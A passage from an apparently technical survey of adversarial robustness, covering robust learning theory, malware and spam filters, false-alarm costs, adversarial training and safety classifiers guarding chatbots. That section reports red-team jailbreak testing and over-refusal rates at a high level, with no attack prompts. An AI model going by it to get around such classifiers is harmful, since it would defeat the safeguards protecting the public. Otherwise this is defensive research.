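| 1 | 99.99% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | almost 100% | about 56% |
| 10 | almost 100% | about 99.5% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, only 58% of its weights have the right sign, and most of their size is noise. On ordinary inputs the errors largely cancel out, but an attacker can push each feature in the direction its weight makes most harmful, so all the errors add up. Training on more examples averages out the noise, and the classifier becomes robust without losing standard accuracy.

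Schmidt and colleagues showed that this holds for any learning program, not only averaging. They let the noise grow with the number of features d, so that one example is enough for a standard accuracy of 99%. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy is at most proportional to ε²√d, and no learning program can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but one example is enough for a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. This may partly explain why researchers had made more progress on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, than on photographs. Rounding is little help to a spam filter with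 yes-or-no features, because a spammer who adds a word switches a feature from one value to the other.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts, one for mislabelling the original input and one for changing the predicted label under attack. Measuring the second part doesn't require the true label. They proved that, in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning can need almost as few labelled examples as ordinary learning, given enough unlabelled data.

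Two results seem to contradict the idea that robustness takes more data. Both use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way (3 for straight lines in a plane). In the worst case over all distributions, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error rate. The best previous guarantee for robust learning could require exponentially more. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that the number needed for ordinary learning is also enough for robust learning, up to a constant factor, if some rule in the family withstands the attack perfectly.

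Both methods train many robust models on random parts of the data and take a majority vote of their predictions. A single robustly trained model can fail however much data it gets. Voting helps because an attacker must find one change that fools half of the models at once, instead of just one model. Montasser also proved that for some families the number of models must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, so in those cases robustness requires more computing time instead of more data.

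These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear rules with 10,000 features have a VC dimension of 10,001, so for an error rate of 1% the worst case is on the order of a million examples for both ordinary and robust learning. The data in the example above were so favourable that ordinary learning needed one training example and robust learning ten, both far below the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that robustness can still require extra data for particular distributions. Their method also cannot overcome the conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues, because it only guarantees accuracy close to the best robust accuracy available.

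Learning to withstand all the allowed changes can take extra data, but according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a classifier can learn to withstand most of them with no more data than ordinary learning needs. This helps against accidental disturbances, but an attacker will look for the changes that still fool the classifier.

### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, asked whether a robust model catches up with a standard one on ordinary inputs, given enough training data. The gap they measured is the difference between the two models' average losses without an attack, not a difference in robust accuracy.

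A simple example has a single feature, with an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other and a standard deviation of 2. Each model gives the feature a weight between −1 and 1. The standard model always uses a weight of 1 or −1, whichever fits the training data better. The robust model does the same only if the feature's average in the training data is larger than the attack limit ε. Otherwise an attacker could reverse which class the feature indicates, so the robust model gives it a weight of 0. The gap then changes with the number of training examples as follows.

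| Training examples | Gap with ε = 0.5 | Gap with ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the weaker attack, the gap grows at first, because the standard model learns to use the feature sooner. It then shrinks as the robust model becomes confident that the attacker can't reverse the feature. With the stronger attack, more data only confirm that the feature is unsafe. The robust model ignores it more and more reliably, and the gap approaches 1. (The published theorem gives a limit of 2, which doesn't seem to follow from its definition of the robust model, but the gap grows and shrinks in the same cases either way.)

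Comparing the feature averages with the attack limit connects the results of Tsipras and Schmidt. In Tsipras's task, the weak features have averages of ±0.04 and the attack limit is 0.08, so a robust model has to ignore them however much data it has. In Schmidt's task, the averages are ±1 and the limit is 0.5, so enough data removes the conflict. In a task with both kinds of features, more data can only partly remove it.

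*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that adding training data can improve a robust model's performance on ordinary inputs, worsen it, or first improve it, then worsen it, then improve it again. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of transformer, that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

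Whether accuracy and robustness conflict also depends on the kind of training data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with hard examples, whose distinguishing signal is smaller than the attack limit. In this model, adding more hard examples to the training data improves standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

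### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust models all date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the average loss of standard accuracy compared with ordinary networks of exactly the same design, where available.

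| Benchmark | Attack limit | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in a straight line | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

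Schmidt and colleagues reported that the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018 was about 47%, and robust training has improved greatly since then. It still lowers standard accuracy, but the same loss would appear if a better classifier existed and nobody had found it, so the loss doesn't prove that a conflict is unavoidable.

Standard and robust accuracy can rise together. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds images from an image generator to the training data and uses the generator's internal features to guide the classifier. Using those features raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 93.2% and robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%, on a smaller network than the record-holding ones. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.6.

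More data and computing power also improve robustness, but the amounts needed are very large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 74%, whose training took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The model's developers predicted that current methods would level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) concludes from 238 training runs that matching human robustness this way would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. These forecasts assume that training methods stay the same.

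*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the levelling-off below 100% partly to attacked images that also fool people, so part of the shortfall may not reflect a weakness in the classifiers. This is another reason for caution about the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. If a change of 8/255 per pixel can make a photograph ambiguous to people, some images lie closer to another class than any pair in the dataset suggests.

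Making a model larger doesn't automatically make it more robust. *LipNeXt* (2026) trains networks whose robustness can be proved for individual inputs. As the networks got larger, standard accuracy kept improving, but the share of inputs with both a correct label and a proof of robustness fell. *LipNeXt* adds generated images to the training data to solve this. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies models that take both images and text and can use extra computing time on each answer. The extra time gave more protection against strong attacks when the underlying model had already had some robust training.

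## What a tighter boundary costs legitimate users

Suppose a filter receives a million legitimate emails, files or payments a day. If a tighter boundary raises its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of them a day instead of 1,000. The two versions would look almost equally good in a table of test results, since one handles 99.9% of legitimate inputs correctly and the other 99%.

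Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 malicious inputs arrive each day and the tighter boundary catches 99% of them instead of 90%, it stops 90 more attacks but blocks 100 additional legitimate inputs for each one. Only 9% of alarms would then be real, compared with 47% before. If 100,000 malicious inputs arrived each day, the tighter boundary would block one additional legitimate input for each extra attack it stopped.

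The ten-feature cube from the earlier sections shows that the harm to legitimate users also grows as the boundary gets tighter. The last two rules in this table are new and accept any input within a fixed distance of the legitimate centre.

| Accept if | False alarms per million legitimate inputs | Share of cube accepted |
|---|---|---|
| sum above 5 | practically none | 50% |
| sum above 7 | about 800 | 1.3% |
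| every feature between 0.6 and 0.9 | about 26,700 | 0.00059% |
| within 0.272 of the centre | 1,000 | 0.00056% |
| within 0.241 of the centre | 10,000 | 0.00017% |

Replacing the sum-above-5 rule with the larger ball causes 1,000 false alarms a day and makes the accepted region about 88,000 times smaller. Tightening the boundary until it causes another 9,000 false alarms a day shrinks the region by a further factor of only 3.4. The number of false alarms also depends on the boundary's shape. The box accepts slightly more space than the larger ball but causes almost 27 times as many false alarms, because its sides are only 0.15 from the centre and cut through the legitimate data. Its corners are 0.47 away, where legitimate inputs almost never fall.

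### Enclosing the legitimate data

The ball works so well because its designer knows exactly where legitimate inputs fall. A one-class classifier has to learn this from examples. The one-class SVM accepts an input x if

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b ≥ 0

where the xᵢ are legitimate training inputs, and training chooses the weights αᵢ and the constant b. As in the radial basis function network described earlier, γ sets how quickly a training input's influence fades with distance. If it fades too quickly, the accepted region breaks up into small islands around individual training inputs, and new legitimate inputs fall between them. Another setting, ν, limits the share of training inputs that the boundary may leave outside. With ν = 0.05 this can be up to 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms per million if new inputs behaved in the same way.

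*Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) compares how well one-class and two-class SVMs detect whether somebody has resized a photograph, smoothed it or changed its contrast. The SVMs used 686 numbers that describe how neighbouring pixels relate. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random manipulated photograph as more suspicious than a random untouched one. The two-class SVM had an AUC of 1.00 for all three manipulations, and the one-class SVM that enclosed the untouched photographs had between 0.95 and 0.99.

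The gap widened when the researchers tested the resizing detectors on photographs that had been altered innocently, by being saved as JPEG files. The training photographs were uncompressed. At a JPEG quality setting of 85, the one-class SVM was right 71% of the time and the two-class SVM 90%. With random noise at the highest level tested, however, the one-class SVM did better, with 82% against 74%.

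The security an enclosure provides varies just as widely. Sethi and colleagues' one-class SVM stopped nearly all free-search attacks on artificial data with ten features but few on the CAPTCHA data. The artificial data formed a single compact cluster, the easiest case for both blocking attacks and avoiding false alarms.

### One and a half classes

Biggio and Corona, in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined one-class and two-class classifiers in 2015, so as to close blind spots while still learning from malicious examples. Their system gives every input three scores:

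- one from a two-class classifier;
- one from a one-class classifier trained on legitimate data;
- one from a one-class classifier trained on malicious data.

A final one-class SVM then encloses the legitimate training data in the three-dimensional space of these scores, so it accepts an input only if the input's combination of scores is typical of legitimate inputs. In the cube, for example, a linear classifier scores the corner where every feature equals 1 as very legitimate, but a one-class classifier does not, and the final SVM can reject this unusual combination.

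Biggio and Corona tested the system on 5,000 emails with 500 word features, and measured detection at false alarm rates of up to 1%. One-class SVMs detected very little spam, even without an attack. Biggio and Corona attribute this to the large number of features and the strict limit on false alarms. The combined system detected about as much spam as the two-class SVM, and its detection rate fell more slowly as a simulated spammer changed more words. On 2,000 PDF files with 114 keyword features, the one-class SVMs did better than they had on spam, and overtook the two-class SVM once the attacker had added enough keywords. The combined system did best under attack, and only slightly worse than the two-class SVM when there was no attack.

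The study of photographs used the same design and measured how much an attacker had to alter an image. The last two columns give the average squared change per pixel.

| Manipulation | AUC, two-class | AUC, one-class | AUC, combined | Change needed, two-class | Change needed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Smoothing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
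| Contrast | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

For each manipulation, the researchers altered 100 images to fool the two-class SVM, and none of these fooled the combined system. But when the simulated attacker knew the combined system and attacked it directly, every attack succeeded. The squared change to the images was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as in the attacks on the two-class SVM, or about 1.3 to 1.7 times as large in straight-line distance. The combined system lost little accuracy, but it gave limited protection against a well-informed attacker.

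The one-class component for untouched photographs still rejected between 77% and 99% of the images that had fooled the combined system. A filter that also required images to pass this component would have stopped most of them, although an attacker could then have designed images to fool that component too. The filter would also have rejected every legitimate image that the component wrongly rejects. Critics of tight boundaries also point out that the attacks that get past one tend to look more like legitimate data.

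### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A filter can also keep its two-class boundary and add a check for inputs that resemble none of the training data. In the cube, suppose the sum-above-5 rule also rejects any input more than 0.272 from both class centres. It then accepts exactly the points in the larger ball from the first table, with 1,000 false alarms per million.

Distance between raw inputs means little for photographs or files, so Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, instead examine the values that an input produces in several layers of a neural network. Their method rejects the input if these values are anomalous, and it doesn't need examples of attacks for training. In tests against an attacker who knows about the check and tries to get around it, the method did better than earlier detectors that examine only the last layer.

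Such a check burdens legitimate users whenever they send something new, and new material can be very common. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store, describing each by a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Of the distinct strings in apps from the test period, 85% had never occurred in the training year. A filter that treated unfamiliar strings as suspicious would probably block many harmless apps.

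Even without such a check, false alarms can rise as legitimate data change. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained a malware classifier on files that VirusTotal had examined before 22 March 2013. With no tightening, its false alarm rate rose from 0.92% on the files that came next to 9.57% on files from February 2014. On a million harmless files a day, that would mean about 86,000 more false alarms daily, far more than the 9,000 in the opening example. A defender who measures false alarms only just after training can badly underestimate the later rate.

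### Monotonic classifiers

Retraining a filter on known attacks can also harm legitimate users. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), earlier work had found that such retraining drastically increases false alarms in malware classifiers. Incer and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't need examples of attacks, based on the fact that attackers can add content to a malicious file more safely than they can remove it.

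Suppose the spam filter from the first section had a third feature, the number of times a message contains the word "meeting", with a weight of −0.5. The spam message with a score of 1 would get through if the spammer added "meeting" three times, since its score would fall to −0.5. A monotonic classifier rules this out. It satisfies the condition

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

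where f is the suspicion score. For a linear filter, this means that no weight may be negative. Incer and colleagues used an ensemble of decision trees instead, and the training program enforced the condition each time it split a tree.

If a monotonic filter catches a malicious file, it will also catch every file that the attacker can make by adding to it. Monotonicity protects against changes of any size, but only in some directions, whereas a wide margin protects against limited changes in any direction. An attacker may therefore still evade a monotonic filter by removing incriminating features. Monotonicity also doesn't require a tight boundary. An input whose features are all zero gets the lowest possible score, so a monotonic filter that accepts anything must accept that input, even if no legitimate input looks like it.

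The guarantee depends on choosing features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the 13 feature categories from an earlier malware detector, some of them only in part, which halved the number of features to about 100,000. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, for example, because an attacker can move to a different server. They kept file operations, since ransomware can't avoid reading and writing files. They merged two ways of loading the same library into a single feature, because attackers can easily swap one for the other. They also reversed the feature for digital signatures, so that it equals 1 when a trusted company has not signed the file, because an attacker can remove a signature but would find it hard to obtain one.

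They tested the classifier on five dates, each time training on 500,000 earlier scans and testing on the next 40,000. They also tried a combined classifier that raises an alarm if either the monotonic or the ordinary classifier does. The table gives averages over the five dates.

| Classifier | Malware detected | False alarms | Detection that added content cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% | none |
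| Monotonic, safe features | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Alarm from either | 75.2% | 1.0% | 56.0% |

With false alarms held at about 1%, the monotonic classifier missed 127 more malicious files per 1,000 than the ordinary one. Incer and colleagues call this the cost of security. The combined classifier avoided almost all of these extra misses. Its monotonic half had to use a stricter threshold, with about 0.5% false alarms, to keep the combined total at 1%, so the guaranteed share fell from 61.9% to 56.0%.

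Microsoft adopted monotonic models in late 2018 and runs them alongside its ordinary ones. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that nothing else catches. Some of this malware carries valid digital signatures, which criminals obtained by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues had assumed that attackers couldn't get a trusted signature, and tried to make this assumption safer by trusting only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in the training data.

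### Which features make the guarantee cheap

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compared feature sets for detecting Windows malware. One was EMBER, a standard collection of several thousand features. Another had only 40 features, chosen because they are hard for an attacker to reduce. The researchers made a third set by removing every EMBER feature that had decreased in any of 1,033 example attacks. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each classifier had detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

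| Features | Random forest: AUC | Random forest: files still caught | Monotonic trees: AUC | Monotonic trees: files still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.962 | 81.0% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| 40 picked by hand | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.762 | 100% |
| EMBER without fragile features | 0.952 | 100% | 0.867 | 100% |

The monotonic trees were easy to evade with the full EMBER features because many of these features aren't monotonic. Some measure the share of a file taken up by a particular byte, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. Removing the fragile features stopped every attack on the random forest and lowered its AUC by only 0.01, although the forest itself wasn't monotonic. This may not work against new kinds of attack, since the researchers had used example attacks to choose the features. Only a monotonic classifier with monotonic features comes with a guarantee, and with the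 40 hand-picked features it was much less accurate.

Herzog and colleagues found a reason for this cost. If a harmless app contains everything a malicious app contains, plus other things, a monotonic detector has to score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't catch the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Whether this happens depends on which features the detector uses. By their count, it affected 32% of malware when the detector used a list of 10,000 features, 14% with a larger list and 3% when it used every string in an app.

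An ordinary neural network can't use strings that were absent from its training data. It also adds up the evidence from the strings it can use, so harmless ones can cancel out suspicious ones. Herzog and colleagues designed a detector that first uses a general language tool to turn any string into a list of numbers. A small network processes each list separately, and the detector keeps the largest value at each position across all the strings. Adding a string can raise these values but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of these values, with no negative weights.

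They trained this detector and several others on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives each detector's F-measure, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms.

| Detector | Ordinary | Monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.305 | 0.236 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37% |
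| Standard neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 65% |
| New design, 10,000 features | 0.429 | 0.350 | 18% |
| New design, all strings | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20% |

An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code got at least 95% of previously detected malware past all but one of the non-monotonic detectors, but none past the monotonic ones. The new monotonic detector performed slightly better than the standard neural network, which has no robustness guarantee, so better features more than made up for the performance lost to monotonicity.

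None of these detectors would be pleasant to use on its own. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malicious. A detector that caught 38% of them, with 38% of its alarms correct (an F-measure of 0.38), would wrongly block about 6.5% of harmless apps.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen users' questions and the model's answers, for example to block help with chemical or biological weapons. A false alarm blocks a question or cuts an answer off halfway. The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get answers that the safeguards should prevent.

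Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe such a system at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any word.

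An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model guarded by their first prototype answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

An improved system added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase isn't directly comparable with the prototype's 44% refusal rate, because the improved system screened only for chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of conversations.

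Much of this improvement came from better data about legitimate use. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, generated more varied examples and reset the thresholds. The classifiers could then learn where harmless chemistry ends, instead of refusing anything that resembled a weapon. The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

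Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on Anthropic's next generation of classifiers. They replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. They then added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first check is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it is a weighted sum of values the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer.

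In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives compute use relative to the older system, not to the model it guards.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
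| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reduced both wrongful refusals and missed attacks, which moving a threshold can't do. Like the malware detector that could read every string, it had more information for telling harmful inputs from legitimate ones.

The vulnerability rates are based on very few cases. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so its advantage over the other two new systems could easily be luck. The three new systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, though the testers' questions and payments changed during the testing.

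Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic.

Using two stages lets the first flag many conversations without causing many refusals. The probe passes on about 5.5% of conversations, or 55,000 in every million. The second stage clears nearly all of these without users noticing, and only about 500 end in a refusal. The second stage also averages the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they stopped more jailbreaks at the same refusal rate than either did alone. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which the first stage only checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such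 as biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes using probes as a first filter before a classifier that takes more compute to run.

Some harmful requests still get through. Experts outside the main test found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found such a jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

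The refusals don't fall evenly on all users. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 100 were about chemistry and all the refusals fell on those, the overall refusal rate of 0.38% would mean that the classifiers refused 38% of chemistry conversations. At the newer rate of 0.050%, they would refuse 5%. The probe may add to this problem, because on its own it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

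## Learning objectives written for an adversary

Most learning programs minimise the average loss on the training data:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and the loss L measures how badly the model does on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Nothing in this objective represents an attacker or inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have proposed several replacements, each based on a different assumption about what an attacker wants and can do.

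### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the largest loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The min-max objective trains a model to minimise its loss under the most damaging changes in S, the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of up to ε per pixel. If this worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the model, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. The attacker can alter every input by the full amount, unlike the attacker in Xu and colleagues' theorem about SVMs.

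For a linear SVM, the worst change within a straight-line distance of ε lowers the score in the right direction by ε‖w‖, so the loss on a point becomes max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖). For a neural network there is no such formula, and the program has to search for a damaging change. Adversarial training does this in a loop:

1. Take a batch of training inputs and move each one to a random point within the attack limit.
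2. Calculate how the loss changes with each feature, and move every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If an input has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs, which keep their original labels.

Mądry and colleagues trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps in each training step. Each attack step had size 2, and the total change to any pixel value was limited to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training took roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

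Danskin's theorem implies that adjusting θ to lower the loss at the worst-case inputs also lowers the min-max objective. The theorem applies only when the loss is smooth and the attacker's problem is solved exactly, and neither condition holds in neural network training. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. This makes it less likely that the attack misses a much more damaging change to an image, but doesn't rule it out.

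On handwritten digits, an ordinary network was 99.2% accurate without an attack, but only 6.4% accurate under a simple one-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3. An adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate without an attack and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8%, and later methods have greatly improved on these results.

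The method can fail in several ways. When the limit on the attack was large, networks trained on one-step attacks resisted those attacks but had no resistance to attacks with more steps. Small networks trained on strong attacks assigned every image to the same class. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply once attacks slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

A min-max objective for a security filter should alter only the malicious inputs in training, because attackers don't alter legitimate ones. In the ten-feature cube from the earlier sections, suppose the attacker can change every feature of a malicious input by up to 0.2. In the worst case, the malicious cluster moves from 0.25 to 0.45 in each feature. The boundary with the widest margin between it and the legitimate cluster at 0.75 is then where the features add up to 6, and the filter accepts 14% of the cube, compared with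 50% for the ordinary boundary at 5. With a limit of 0.4, the boundary moves to 7 and the filter accepts 1.3%. This one-sided objective can therefore also make free search harder, although it was designed for attackers who make limited changes. The filter still accepts the corner where every feature equals 1. If training also alters the legitimate inputs, the two shifts cancel out and the boundary stays at 5.

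### A separate limit for each input

Adversarial training uses the same limit on the size of changes for every input, but some inputs start much closer to the boundary than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed in *MMA Training* that the effect depends on an input's margin, which is its distance to the boundary. If the limit is smaller than the margin, each successful training step raises a lower bound on the margin. If the limit is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. For instance, if a change of size 2 already pushes an input across the boundary, lowering the loss on changes of size 8 doesn't guarantee that the input's margin will grow.

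MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. Its objective contains the distance directly:

minimise over θ: Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ)) + β Σ L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The first sum covers the inputs the model labels correctly, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the boundary. Inputs further away than d_max add nothing, so the program mainly acts on those that are easy to push across the boundary. The second sum covers the inputs the model gets wrong, whose labels must be corrected first.

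The distance from an input to a network's decision boundary has no simple formula, but Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away from the input. For each correctly labelled input, their program runs an attack at the distance it found last time, then searches along the direction of that attack for the point where it crosses the boundary. If that point is closer to the input than d_max, the program trains on it with the original label. Training on these points alone made the loss so flat around each input that the boundary was hard to find with the attack, so the researchers added the ordinary loss with a weight of one third.

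Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% were still within 0.05 of the boundary after adversarial training with a fixed straight-line limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a d_max of 3. The next table gives accuracy under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, measured on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | Limit 8 | Limit 16 | Limit 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
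| Fixed limit of 16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed limit of 24 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Limit raised gradually to 24 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, d_max of 12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max of 32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

With a fixed limit of 24, the network did hardly better than guessing among the ten classes. Raising the limit gradually prevented this, as the theory predicts, because the limit then starts out below most distances. MMA training was much less sensitive to its setting, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know how much an attacker can change. But TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy and for stability under attack, did better at a limit of 8, reaching 52.9% with about the same standard accuracy as the last row.

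Both objectives need a measure of change that matches the attacker's difficulties, and both impose a hard limit or a cap. An alternative is to charge the attacker for larger changes. Sethi and colleagues describe an objective of this kind by Colbaugh and Glass:

min over w, max over a: Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + a)) + β‖w‖³ − α‖a‖³

The attacker shifts all inputs by the same vector a and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. This might suit a spammer who edits one template and sends it to everyone. But the attacker's benefit is still defined as the defender's loss, while real attackers have goals of their own.

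### Attackers with their own goals

A spammer wants to sell something and doesn't care how many legitimate emails the filter blocks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the two sides separate payoffs. In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through and, in the simplest version, paid 1 for each word added to it. The defender's objective was

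maximise over filters C: the average of U(C(A(x)), y)

where A(x) is the message that the attacker sends in place of x, and U is the defender's payoff for giving it a label when the true label is y. Legitimate messages stay as they are.

The initial filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from the individual words. The attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message accepted, and makes those changes if the total is below 20. When the new filter receives a message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into x′.

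Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain kind of message makes up 1% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of unaltered spam. An ordinary filter assigns odds of 10 to 1 that such a message is legitimate. But if the attacker disguises another 6% of spam as messages of this kind, the odds become about 6 to 1 in favour of spam. Whether the filter should then block these messages depends on the penalty for a false alarm. With the payoffs that Dalvi and colleagues used, it should block them if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1 when the penalty is 10, but only if they exceed 50.5 to 1 when the penalty is 100.

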